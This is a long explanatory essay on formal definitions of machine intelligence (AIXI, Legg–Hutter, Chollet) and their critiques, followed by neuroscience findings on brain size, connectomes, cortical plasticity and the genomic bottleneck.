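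The possibility claim still stands because electricians don't pick one of the 256 rules at random. Suppose they always connect a lamp to a single switch, sometimes installing the switch upside down. Then only six rules are possible, and a learner who knows this needs three examples. The lamp's state at 000 shows whether the switch is upside down. Its state at 001 shows whether the lamp is connected to the third switch and, if not, its state at 010 shows which of the other two controls it. The learner then gets all five remaining settings right. The same learner would make mistakes in a house where flipping any switch changes the lamp, as on many staircases. To learn everything people can do, a machine needs a prior that suits the things people do, and the theorem does not rule out such a prior.

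François Chollet, an AI researcher, takes the theorem to mean that "to learn from data, one must make assumptions about it". In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that people learn some things so fast because of inborn assumptions, and that these should not be seen mainly as a limitation.

### A prior for every possible world

A learner meant for every kind of task would need a prior that suits any world with a pattern in it. The usual candidate is a preference for simplicity. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, built this preference into a score for any agent at all, whether human, animal or machine. They turned their verbal definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a sum over every computable environment μ:

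Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, or more exactly the rule that fixes what it does next after any history of actions and observations.
- μ is an environment, which receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. It is computable if a program could stand in for it.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1, with less weight on the distant future.
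- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that reproduces the environment, so simple environments have a small K.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score.

Legg and Hutter used rewards because nobody can explain a goal to a rat or to an unfamiliar machine. The preference for simplicity has a precedent in a human test, Raven's progressive matrices, where people continue a series of shapes and the right answer follows the simplest pattern that fits.

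The weights strongly favour simple environments. Suppose only three environments exist, with programs of 3, 5 and 10 bits. One agent earns 0.9, 0.5 and 0 in them, so its score is 0.9/8 + 0.5/32 + 0 = 0.128. Another earns 0.6, 0.9 and 1, so its score is 0.6/8 + 0.9/32 + 1/1,024 = 0.104. The first agent ranks higher although it earns nothing in the most complicated environment. If a hospital ward takes even a few hundred bits more to describe than a simple game, skill at nursing will make almost no difference to the score. A high score therefore does not guarantee that an agent can do what people do, even though the measure covers every environment.

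Hutter had already described the agent with the highest possible score, which he called AIXI. It works as follows.

1. AIXI starts with every computable environment and gives each one its weight, 2^(−K).
2. After every observation it lowers the weight of the environments that made the observation unlikely, and drops those that ruled it out.
3. It works out the expected reward of each possible plan, averaged over the remaining environments according to their weights.
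4. It takes the first action of the best plan, observes what happens and returns to step 2.

AIXI starts with no knowledge of objects, language or other people, only a preference for short programs, so it is the closest thing in mathematics to a learner that needs only the capacity to learn.

No computer can run AIXI, because confirming that a program is the shortest one for some environment requires knowing what every shorter program does. Some of those programs run forever, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which ones. Extra computing power doesn't solve this, because any real machine has to stop checking at some point and may miss a shorter program that fits the environment.

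Even with impossible computing power, AIXI would depend on an arbitrary choice of reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs. Defining K requires this choice because a program's length depends on the language it is written in. One language might have a single command for "play chess", while another needs thousands of lines. The choice of machine therefore determines which environments count as simple.

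The choice of machine is fairly harmless for a learner that only predicts. A translator of fixed length can turn programs for one machine into programs for another, so changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of mistakes. But Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that no such guarantee exists for AIXI, Hutter's own invention, which has to act as well as predict.

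Their most striking example is the dogmatic prior. They pick any routine, then choose a reference machine that makes one particular world look very likely. In this world, an agent that keeps to the routine notices nothing unusual, but an agent that departs from it even once never gets a reward again.

Suppose AIXI gives this punishing world a probability of 91 percent and an ordinary world 9 percent, and that the routine earns 0.15. A departure earns nothing in the punishing world and at most 1 in the ordinary one, so its expected reward is at most 0.09. AIXI therefore keeps to the routine, even if a departure would actually earn 0.9. The two worlds look identical to an agent that follows the routine, so the probabilities never change and AIXI never finds out. A baker who is convinced that her oven will explode at any setting except 230 degrees is in the same position, because she never tries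 another setting and so never gets evidence that she is wrong.

Another choice of machine makes AIXI indifferent between all its actions. Leike and Hutter make every program begin with random bits that scramble the agent's actions. Moving left is then as likely to work as moving right at every step, so all plans look equally good to the agent throughout its lifetime.

Legg and Hutter's score also depends on the reference machine. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that a policy gets the highest score under a given prior if it is optimal for that prior. If the score is computed with a different prior, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum, and any computable policy can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

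Both of these machines are contrived. The scrambling machine has no programs shorter than the agent's lifetime. But there is no agreed test for which machines are natural, so a defender of AIXI can't just exclude the bad ones. A more practical remedy is to make the agent explore by sometimes trying actions that have low expected reward under its prior. This would help the baker, but somebody has to build in the tendency to explore too. The trap is also less serious for a system that learns from records of what people have tried, since they have done some of the exploring for it.

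### Skill in relation to priors and experience

Chollet wanted a measure of intelligence that could guide research. A developer can give a system skill at nearly any task through enough built-in knowledge or practice, so skill is poor evidence of intelligence. Chollet therefore defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) expresses the core of this definition as the speed of learning a skill divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure needed to learn it.

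An example with invented numbers shows how the ratio works. Two programs learn the same board game, and a tester measures what each started with and what each saw during practice.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in knowledge of the game | 8,000 bits | 500 bits |
| Information from practice | 2,000 bits | 500 bits |
| Final skill, out of 100 | 90 | 60 |
| Skill per 1,000 bits | 9 | 60 |

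Program A has more acquired ability and would win most games against program B. But B gets more than six times as much skill out of each bit, so it has more learning capacity and would probably do better if both had to learn a new game from scratch with the same small amount of practice.

The full definition also gives more credit when the test differs from the practice. Chollet gives an example with three points on a line. A learner sees that −0.75 has the label "false" and 0.15 has the label "true", and must then label −0.1, which is "true". The shortest rule that fits the first two points is "true if the number is above zero", and it gets the third one wrong. A learner that keeps both points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right, because −0.1 is 0.25 from the "true" point and 0.65 from the "false" one. The second method takes more space to write down, but it handles unexpected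 cases better. In such cases the simplest account of the past is a poor guide, which counts against the idea that a preference for simplicity is the only prior a learner needs. But "copy the nearest point" is also a prior, and it would fail where neighbouring points tend to have different labels.

Deciding which priors to put in the denominator is hard. Chollet counts knowledge about the world, such as the idea that objects persist when nobody is looking. He doesn't count built-in learning strategies, because in his view they are the intelligence that the test is meant to measure. He admits that the boundary is partly subjective, since the brain's machinery for navigation could fit either category. Any definition based on learning also requires someone to choose the tasks. Chollet chooses human ones and rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to do without a human frame of reference.

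Chollet's formal definition of intelligence measures priors and difficulty by the length of the shortest program. No computer can find that program in every case, so researchers can only estimate both. His ARC tests are a practical substitute, made up of unfamiliar puzzles that require little knowledge.

Chen (2026) objects in *On the universal definition of intelligence* that a definition based on learning efficiency assumes a constant learning rate. For example, one student might learn very quickly at first but slow down after mastering 90 percent of a subject, while another starts slowly but learns faster than the first from that point on. Most subjects have no natural end, so learning efficiency doesn't determine which student is more intelligent.

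Chollet's definition partly accounts for this, because it measures the efficiency of reaching a stated level of skill. Suppose the first student reaches 60 percent in 20 hours and never gets past 92, while the second needs 50 hours for 60 percent and 150 hours for 95. The first is more efficient at reaching 60 percent and the second at reaching 95, so the ranking depends on which level the tester chooses. Similarly, how fast a machine learns at the start doesn't show where its ability will level off.

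Chen further objects that children learn better than adults in many studies, so by this definition people would become less intelligent as they grow up. That is a fair complaint about ordinary usage, since few people would call a five-year-old more intelligent than her mother. He also argues that AI systems would already count as far more intelligent than people, since they can absorb hundreds of thousands of examples in a short time. This objection is much weaker, because Chollet divides by the amount of experience rather than the time taken, so a system that needs hundreds of thousands of examples gets a low score.

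One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, doubts that efficient learning covers everything people mean by intelligence, but finds it hard to deny that it is one manifestation of intelligence. This is probably the most reasonable view.

### A proof that human-like behaviour is too hard to learn

Everything so far leaves open how long learning takes. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove that no practical method can produce a human-like mind by learning from data. If the proof is correct, the scaling claim is false, and the possibility claim is true only in a sense that wouldn't help an engineer.

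Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works in ideal conditions. She has an error-free record of human behaviour that pairs each situation with something a person might do in it, and she can draw as many examples from it as she has time for. She may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. The researchers also grant that human thought is a form of computation, so the kind of program she wants exists.

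Her target is very low. In each situation s, some set of behaviours would be human-like, out of all the behaviours the program could produce. The program A that she ends up with has to satisfy

probability that A's behaviour in s is human-like ≥ (number of human-like behaviours) / (number of all behaviours) + ε

If 10 behaviours out of 1,000 are human-like, random choice picks a human-like one 1 percent of the time, and she has to beat that by the margin ε. The margin may shrink as situations get longer and more complicated, but no faster than one over some fixed power of their length. She doesn't have to succeed on every attempt, as long as her chance of success stays within the same kind of limit.

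van Rooij and colleagues prove that this problem is intractable. A problem is tractable if the time it takes grows no faster than a fixed power of n, the number of bits needed to describe the input. For n = 100, a method that takes n^3 steps needs a million of them, and one that takes 2^n steps needs about 10^30. Their argument starts from another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance, which is easiest to picture as a panel with n switches and a lamp. An observer can watch the lamp at random settings. Somebody promises that one of two things is true. Either a short and fast program predicts the lamp perfectly, or no short program predicts it noticeably better than a coin toss. The observer has to say which.

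The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard, although it sounds easy. A fast method for solving it would also yield fast methods for a huge family of puzzles and planning problems that nobody has found a fast way to solve. Nearly all computer scientists believe that no such methods exist, but nobody has proved it, so the conclusion that this problem has no fast solution depends on that belief.

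The rest of the argument is a proof by contradiction.

1. Suppose Dr. Ingenia has a fast learning method.
2. Give it examples from the panel, with switch settings as the situations and the lamp's state as the behaviour.
3. Test the program it produces on fresh settings. Repeat the whole procedure several times and keep the best program.
4. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, the lamp must be predictable. If it doesn't, the lamp is almost certainly unpredictable, because the method would otherwise have found something.
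5. Dr. Ingenia's method has now solved Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible if Hirahara's problem is as hard as people believe. So she can't have such a method.

This goes further than the no-free-lunch theorem, where the learner failed because most rules have no pattern. Even if a short, fast program generates all the data, the learner can't find that program in a reasonable time. A preference for simplicity would be enough for AIXI, which has unlimited time to search, but not for a real machine. Cryptographers rely on much the same fact. The hash functions that protect passwords are short programs, yet nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from their output.

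van Rooij and colleagues draw bold conclusions. They write that any system built in the next few decades will at best be a "decoy", and that people who find their AI human-like haven't tested it hard enough. They extend this to separate abilities such as language and reasoning. Building the parts of a mind one by one doesn't help either, because if engineers could make all the parts quickly and join them quickly, they would have a fast way to make the whole.

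*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a gap in step 2. The lamp's behaviour can follow any pattern that a reasonably fast program can generate, but Dr. Ingenia's method only had to work on human behaviour. A method that learns human behaviour very well might fail completely on an arbitrary lamp, in which case there is no contradiction. The proof shows only that no fast method learns every such pattern, which computer scientists had known in some form since the 1980s.

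Guerzhoy shows how much this matters by replacing "human behaviour" in the proof with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a large collection that researchers use to test computer vision. Every step of the proof still holds, so ImageNet would be impossible to learn, but a convolutional network learned it well in 2012. One could even "prove" that a machine can't learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones. A problem can be hard in general while the cases that interest people are easy, because those cases have a structure that a suitable learner can use. Photographs have such a structure, and so do human chess moves, which at least obey the rules of chess.

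Guerzhoy doubts that the proof can be repaired by arguing that human behaviour does contain unlearnable patterns, because people can carry out any procedure in their heads, including the ones that produce such patterns. People have small working memories and do long calculations on paper. If the record of their behaviour includes the intermediate steps, the procedure becomes much easier to learn. If it leaves them out, the problem may become hard only in an uninteresting way. For example, no learner can predict messages encrypted with a secret random key, but nobody would say that a machine lacks human intelligence for that reason.

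Children are a further reason for doubt. They come to behave like human beings within about twenty years, with far worse data than Dr. Ingenia's. She may use any method, including one that starts with a copy of a newborn's brain, so if the theorem applied to human behaviour, it would apply to that method too. Language models are also hard to reconcile with the claim that existing systems fail even the very low target, because they continue human sentences with plausible words far more often than a random choice would. A defender can correctly reply that intractability concerns how the computation required grows as situations become more complicated, and that no finite set of tests can refute a statement about growth. But for the same reason, the theorem doesn't establish how much computation is required to learn to handle situations as complicated as the ones people meet.

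Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved the opposite. Perhaps human behaviour contains an important part that no practical learner can pick up, and perhaps nobody will ever find a prior that suits the rest. The rebuttal shows only that the answer depends on facts about human behaviour, which the proof does not include.

### Whether human brains are general

The same issues arise in the dispute over whether human intelligence is general. Demis Hassabis argues that it is, while Goldfeder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, disagree. Hassabis bases his case on what a brain could learn with enough time, memory and data.

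A count of possible tasks favours LeCun's side. There are 2^64 possible pictures made of 64 squares, each black or white. A task might be to answer yes or no to each picture according to some rule. The number of possible rules is 2 to the power of 2^64, or roughly 2 to the power of 18 billion billion. A brain that can store a million billion bits, which is a generous estimate, can be in at most 2 to the power of a million billion different states. It could therefore represent only a tiny fraction of the rules, even for pictures this small. Goldfeder and colleagues say that we feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots.

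Nearly all of those rules, however, are just lists of 2^64 unrelated answers, which nobody would want to learn. Hassabis was talking about what is computable given enough memory, and a learner with enough memory could store the list. A fairer test would use only rules that a short program can express. A person with pen and paper can carry out any program step by step, and to that extent Hassabis is right that brains are universal. But carrying out a given program is much easier than finding it from examples. The surest general method is to try every program in order of length, with a limit on how long each one may run. There are about 10^30 programs of 100 bits, and trying them all at a billion a second would take some forty trillion years, so the "enough time" Hassabis refers to may be very long.

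Human performance on similar problems suggests that people don't search in this general way. Chollet reports that people are very good at finding the shortest route through a small number of points on a map. When researchers ask for the longest route instead, people do worse than one of the simplest procedures, which is to keep going to the farthest point. People also handle puzzles about shapes well in two dimensions, less well in three and hardly at all in four. An animal that had to find its way home across open country would have reason to be better at short routes and two dimensions, but a fully general learner would not. Goldfeder and colleagues make a similar point with Moravec's paradox, the observation that walking is hard for computers and chess is easy, while the reverse is true for people.

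Their theoretical arguments are weaker. They use the no-free-lunch theorem against any definition of AGI that covers every task, which is fair, but the theorem doesn't rule out a single system that learns everything people can learn. They also argue that a system that divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks has none left for each. This assumes that nothing learned for one task helps with another. Learning to read takes a child a few years and then helps with law, cookery and chemistry, so a new subject can take less effort as the number of subjects grows.

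Chollet agrees with LeCun's side that human intelligence is highly specialised, and calls it general only in a limited sense. But he thinks engineers could in theory build systems that cover the same range of tasks as people and generalise as well within it. He sees no reason to assume that human efficiency is the upper limit.

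## What brain studies explain about how intelligence arises

Every learner needs a prior that suits its tasks, and the human brain evidently has one that suits what people do. If neuroscientists could explain how the brain works, engineers would know what that prior contains and perhaps how to copy it. Researchers have looked for an explanation by comparing the brains of people with high and low test scores, and by mapping nervous systems cell by cell.

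### Brain size, brain regions and test scores

People with larger brains score slightly higher on intelligence tests. Researchers once had to measure heads from the outside, but magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) lets them measure the brains of living people. The first study of this kind, on healthy men, found a correlation of 0.51 between brain volume and IQ. Most later studies found much weaker correlations.

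In *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022) combined 86 studies with more than 26,000 participants and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ. Three earlier syntheses had found 0.33, 0.24 and 0.31, partly because they included different studies and corrected for different errors. Pietschnig and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with many reasonable choices of studies and methods. Most results were in the mid-0.20s, with a range of 0.10 to 0.37. They also found signs that selective reporting had inflated the average somewhat.

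*Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* reports a similar result from a single large sample, using four mental tests and brain scans from a British health study. Among its 18,426 participants, aged 44 to 81, the correlation between total brain volume and general intelligence was 0.276, according to *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*.

A correlation of 0.24 means that brain volume accounts for about 6 percent of the variance in IQ. If one person's brain volume is a standard deviation above another's, her IQ is on average 0.24 × 15 = 3.6 points higher. But IQ varies almost as much among people with the same brain volume as it does in the whole population, with a standard deviation of 14.6 points instead of 15. If both measures follow a bell curve, the larger-brained of two people picked at random has the higher IQ about 58 percent of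 the time.

The correlation also doesn't show that larger brains cause higher scores. Larger brains may process information better, but good food in childhood could improve both brain growth and test scores. Men have considerably larger brains than women on average, yet the sexes differ little or not at all in average intelligence, so size can't be the only factor. These results fit Alexander's idea that larger and better arranged networks learn more, but they suggest that most of the differences in scores come from arrangement, experience and other factors rather than size.

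In 2007 Rex Jung and Richard Haier reviewed 37 brain-imaging studies to find which regions matter for intelligence, and proposed the parieto-frontal integration theory. In their account, areas towards the back of the brain process what a person sees and hears, the parietal cortex (behind the crown of the head) combines it into something more abstract, and the frontal cortex tests possible answers. They argued that intelligence depends on how well these areas and the fibres between them work together. Later theories put less weight on particular regions. Aron Barbey argued in 2018 that general intelligence comes from how easily networks across the whole brain reorganise to suit a task. In the same year Julien Dubois and colleagues used the brain activity of 884 people at rest to predict their scores on the g factor. The predictions accounted for about 20 percent of the variance, over three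 times as much as brain size does. However, years of reading may change a person's brain, so these patterns could be a result of intelligence as well as a cause.

Brain damage provides better evidence about causes, because a stroke or tumour comes before the loss of ability. In *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence*, Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues (2022) gave difficult matrix puzzles to 227 patients with damage on one side of the brain and to 165 healthy people. Only the patients with frontal damage did worse than the healthy group, and the difference was greater when the damage was on the right. This is evidence against theories that reasoning depends on areas spread widely over the brain.

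Lesion studies are hard to interpret because nearly every mental test also draws on general ability. A patient who fails a language test may have lost something specific to language or something that helps with all tests. Sozer, Griffis and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition disconnected*, tried to separate the two. In an earlier version of the study, with 473 patients, they mapped the brain damage associated with poor language, memory, spatial ability and speed. After they removed the part of each score that reflected general ability, the maps overlapped less. Specific abilities therefore seem to have partly separate locations in the brain, even though scores on them are correlated.

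None of this explains intelligence in a way an engineer could use. A driver can discover that her car won't start without its battery and still not know how to build an engine.

### Wiring maps of the worm, the fly and the mouse

A more direct approach is to map every nerve cell (neuron) in a nervous system and every synapse, the contact point where one neuron passes a signal to another. This wiring map is called a connectome. Biologists have had one since the 1980s for *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. Yet *Novel Technological Advances in Functional Connectomics in C. elegans* concludes that the wiring does not predict how the worm's nervous system produces its behaviour.

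In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) measured how poorly the worm's wiring map predicts its neurons' responses. They used light to activate one neuron at a time in 113 worms and recorded how the other neurons responded, covering 23,433 pairs. They also used the wiring map to simulate what each response should be. Pairs with larger predicted responses tended to have larger real ones. Across all pairs, however, the predictions were less accurate than simply assuming the average response for every pair. Adjusting the strength of each connection to fit the measurements helped, but agreement remained poor.

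The worm's wiring map makes poor predictions partly because neurons also release chemicals that drift through the surrounding fluid to cells they don't touch. In mutant worms that lack one form of this signalling, the map's predictions were somewhat better but still not good. The same molecular machinery is widespread in mammals, so wiring maps of their brains will also miss these signals.

The maps have grown quickly. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) maps the complete brain of a female fruit fly, with 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses between them. *See a map of the male fruit fly brain* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announces a map of a male's brain and central nervous system, with 166,000 neurons according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*.

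When researchers compared the female fly's map with an earlier map of part of another fly's brain, the numbers of each cell type and the strong connections largely agreed. The two flies had lived different lives, so most of the wiring pattern probably comes from their genes. The main neurons of the mushroom body, which flies need for learning and remembering smells, varied far more, and some of their connections are close to random. A fly's brain therefore seems to be mostly standard, with more variation in the part that stores what it learns.

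In 1979 Francis Crick said it was no use asking for the exact wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain and the firing of all its neurons. Bae, Baptiste and colleagues came close to producing both in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (2025). They recorded about 75,000 neurons while a mouse watched videos, then cut that piece of brain into nearly 28,000 slices and spent six months photographing them with electron microscopes. The reconstruction contains more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses. An early finding is that neurons with similar responses tend to connect to each other, within and across visual areas. The data come from one mouse, people have checked the computer's tracing for only some of the neurons, and a human brain has a volume of more than a million cubic millimetres.

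Researchers can also predict this activity without explaining it. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* describes an artificial neural network trained on recordings from mouse visual cortex. Researchers can use the network to simulate experiments that would take too long on an animal, but to learn from it why the neurons respond as they do, they would also have to explain how the network works.

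### Testing the methods on a microchip

Many neuroscientists hope that more data of this kind will eventually reveal how brains compute. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested that hope on a chip whose workings people already understood, the MOS 6502, used in early computers such as the Apple I and the Commodore 64. A near-identical version ran the Atari games console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip and traced the connections of all 3,510 transistors (tiny electrical switches). Jonas and Kording used a simulation of the chip to start three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated the games as an animal's behaviour.

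They had complete data and could damage any part they liked. They then applied the standard methods of neuroscience.

| Method | Result | Why it explained so little |
|---|---|---|
| Sort the parts into types by their connections | Several "types" of transistor | The chip has only one physical type |
| Remove one part at a time | 1,565 removals made no difference, 1,560 stopped all three games, and 385 stopped only one or two | Transistors do simple jobs such as helping to add numbers, and none is made for a particular game |
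| Relate the activity of single parts to the screen | A few transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the latest pixel | The examples they examined had no direct role in setting the brightness |
| Use one region's past activity to predict another's | Several links that really exist | The method missed an obvious link between two of the chip's stores for numbers |
| Reduce all the activity to a few patterns | Patterns that matched the chip's clock and its signal for reading and writing memory | Knowing about these signals doesn't tell anyone how the chip processes information |

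A student of electrical engineering can explain how the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, sends numbers to a unit that adds them and stores the result. None of the results in the table lead to that explanation. The lesion results are particularly misleading, because a researcher who didn't know how the chip works could conclude from them that a particular transistor is dedicated to Donkey Kong.

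Jonas and Kording caution that their results may not apply to brains, which have many types of cell and more specialised regions that might make some of these methods work better. The three games were also poor experiments, because each uses most of the chip at once. A program that only added numbers might have led them to the adding circuit. The test still undermines the idea that complete data would be enough, because the data here were complete.

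The chip simulation runs the games correctly because its makers had the full wiring map and knew exactly what a transistor does. Someone could therefore copy a machine in full without being able to explain it. For the worm, biologists have the wiring map but don't know enough about what each neuron does with its inputs, and their simulations so far don't work well.

### Whether the cortex is a general learner

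Brain research could help settle how much of the brain is a general learner, which may be easier to find out than how the brain computes. The debate centres on the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, which is essential for human language, planning and much of perception. In 1978 the neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that every part of the cortex runs the same basic procedure, and that the visual area handles vision only because its input comes from the eyes.

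The cortex looks fairly uniform under a microscope. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, notes that the wiring of the visual cortex is quite similar to that of the auditory cortex, though each has some peculiarities, and that researchers have long suspected that the cortex repeats one small standard circuit many times. He also points out that modern humans appeared only a few hundred thousand years ago, while the basic organisation of the cortex is about 100 million years old. There is no evidence that human brains use any principle that mouse brains lack. If they don't, humans probably didn't have to evolve a special brain structure for algebra or law.

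However, similar wiring at this scale is weak evidence that the brain starts without innate knowledge. The chip that Jonas and Kording studied uses one type of transistor throughout, yet its regions have different functions. Innate knowledge could be in details of the brain's connections that are too fine to notice when comparing two areas.

Experiments on newborn ferrets provide better evidence. From the late 1980s, Mriganka Sur and colleagues operated on ferrets so that nerve fibres from the eyes grew into the relay station that normally supplies the auditory cortex. As the animals grew up, cells in the auditory cortex began responding to light. Many responded most strongly to lines at a particular angle, as cells in the visual cortex do, and the cells formed a rough map of these angles. In a later experiment, the team rewired only one side of the brain. They trained the ferrets to go to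 one spout when they heard a sound and another when they saw a light using the normal side. When a light appeared where they could see it only with the rewired side, the ferrets mostly went to the spout for light, apparently using their auditory cortex to see.

When the ferrets' auditory cortex processed visual input, its maps were less orderly than those of a normal visual cortex, and the ferrets' vision through it was less sharp. So the input largely determines what an area of cortex does, but the area also seems better prepared for its usual input.

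In 1996, Norihiro Sadato and colleagues found that the visual cortex of people who had been blind from an early age became active when they read Braille with their fingers. This activity might have been a side effect, so the following year Leonardo Cohen and colleagues disrupted the area with magnetic pulses. The pulses caused blind readers to make more mistakes but did not affect sighted people identifying raised letters by touch. Later studies found that the visual cortex of people born blind also responds to spoken language.

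Researchers dispute how much these areas change. In 2023 the neuroscientist Tamar Makin and a co-author reviewed the classic cases, including the ferrets and the blind readers, and argued that the brain mostly strengthens abilities an area already has. The visual cortex receives some input from touch and hearing in sighted people too, and blindness may simply make that input more important. If Makin and her co-author are right, the area learns new content but doesn't become a different kind of processor.

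Other parts of the brain do useful work with little or no experience. Zador cites mice that defend themselves against a shape looming overhead and rats that avoid fox urine. In rats, certain cells in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, become active only when the animal is in a particular place. Together these cells form a map, and young rats have one the first time they explore an open space outside the nest. They learn which cell goes with which corner without having to learn how to make maps. Zador calls this kind of arrangement a scaffold, on which the animal builds what it learns.

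He thinks face recognition works the same way. Newborns already tell faces apart, the patch of cortex that handles faces is in much the same place from person to person, and people who lose it have permanent trouble recognising faces. If any piece of cortex could do any job, another piece should be able to take over. But that argument is about adults, whose brains are less flexible than those of newborn ferrets, and the patch may depend on experience. In 2017 Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues reported that monkeys raised without seeing faces did not develop the usual face areas. Perhaps the genes supply only a tendency to look at faces and a region that is good at fine detail in the centre of vision.

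### The genomic bottleneck

Anything innate has to be passed on through the genome, an organism's complete set of DNA. Zador uses the genome's size to set an upper limit on how much can be innate. The human genome has about 3 billion letters. Each letter is one of four, which takes 2 bits to record, so the genome holds about 6 billion bits, roughly six times the storage Turing guessed a program would need to pass for a person.

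A brain has about 100 billion neurons with at least a thousand synapses each, or 100 trillion synapses in all. To list the wiring, the genome would have to name the target of every synapse. Picking one neuron out of 100 billion takes about 37 bits, because 2^37 is roughly 137 billion. The full list would therefore need

100 trillion × 37 bits = 3.7 million billion bits

That is about 600,000 times more than the genome can hold, even if every letter concerned the brain. Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. It doesn't arise in the worm, whose genome holds about 200 million bits. A table showing which of its 302 neurons connect to each other would have 302 × 302, or about 91,000, entries, so it would fit easily.

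Large brains must therefore grow by rules. A single rule, such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours", can wire up a grid of any size. A slightly longer one might connect neurons with one chemical marker to neurons with another. The genome can also specify a small circuit once, which development then repeats thousands of times. This would explain why the cortex looks so uniform.

People on both sides of the debate about learning use this arithmetic. Those who think the brain is mainly a general learner reason that if the genes can't specify the wiring, most of what an adult brain contains must come from experience. They think a short rule for learning would fit in the genome. One of Zador's examples of a short rule is "find the network that plays Go as well as possible", given the rules of the game.

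Zador himself concludes that most animal behaviour is innate. Newborn spiders already know how to hunt, foals walk on their first day, and squirrels only a few months old leap between branches, so none of these animals has time for long training. He also notes that closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and that young mice raised by foster mothers of the other species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents, so learning at the nest can't explain the difference. Rules can evidently encode quite specific behaviour, and the genome's 6 billion bits leave room for a great many such rules.

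Zador also argues that evolution can favor inborn abilities over learned ones. If two species end up equally capable, but one is nearly that capable at birth and the other needs a month to learn, more of the first will survive to breed. Learning has the advantage only where it leads to better performance in the end, for example because surroundings change. A fruit-eating animal might inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local trees are.

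The bottleneck limits how much information can be innate, but it doesn't show how close the human genome comes to that limit, so it doesn't settle which side is right. It also doesn't follow that experience supplies the rest. To provide 3.7 million billion bits in twenty years, experience would have to add almost 9 million bits to the brain every waking second. More likely, chance determines many of the exact connections as the brain grows, and a great many different wirings would work equally well.

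In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), Shuvaev, Lachi, Zador and colleagues tested on a computer whether a small "genome" can produce a large network that works from birth.

1. They gave every unit in a large network a short label and trained the network briefly on a task, such as recognising handwritten digits.
2. They trained a much smaller network, the genome, to take the labels of any two units and output the strength of the connection between them.
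3. They threw away the large network's connections and let the genome generate new ones.
4. They trained the new network briefly and repeated the cycle hundreds of times.

The network for digits had 636,010 adjustable numbers, and its genome had 1,973, or 322 times fewer. A network built from this genome recognised 94 percent of new digits without any training of its own, compared with 10 percent for a network with random connections and about 98 percent for a fully trained one. With a genome 1,038 times smaller than the network, accuracy was still 79 percent. The method also worked for photographs, where accuracy before training was 76 percent with 92-fold compression, and for a simple shooting game, where a network compressed almost 500-fold played nearly as well as a trained one.

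The innate networks started at a higher level than other networks but then improved along the same path, so the genome did not make learning faster, at least on the task for which it had evolved. Results on related tasks were mixed. A genome for recognizing digits slightly slowed learning to recognize pictures of clothes. A genome for recognizing photographs helped with house numbers as much as copying the whole trained network did, although it transferred 92 times fewer values. Copying only the early stages of processing worked better through the genome than directly.

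The simulation shows that compact rules can encode skill. It provides less evidence about how brains came to be, because the compression was several thousandfold at best, far short of what a human brain would need. The method also lets each generation pass what it has learned directly back to the genome, which animals can't do, as Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge.

### Byrnes's division of the brain

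In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, tries to reconcile a cortex that learns with obvious instincts by dividing the brain into two systems. The larger one includes the cortex, hippocampus and cerebellum, and makes up about 96 percent of the human brain's volume. He thinks it learns from scratch, meaning that its output is useless to the animal at first and becomes useful only through learning. The smaller system is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, which evolved much earlier. It contains the instincts and drives, such as hunger, pain, curiosity and an interest in other people, and sends the rest of the brain signals that mark results as good or bad.

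Byrnes accepts that genes determine the learning procedure, the large-scale wiring and the settings for each region, much as an engineer designs a network before training it, so this is not quite a blank slate. In the terms used for the baker and her oven, evolution supplies the update rule, the goal and some of the prior, while experience supplies the knowledge.

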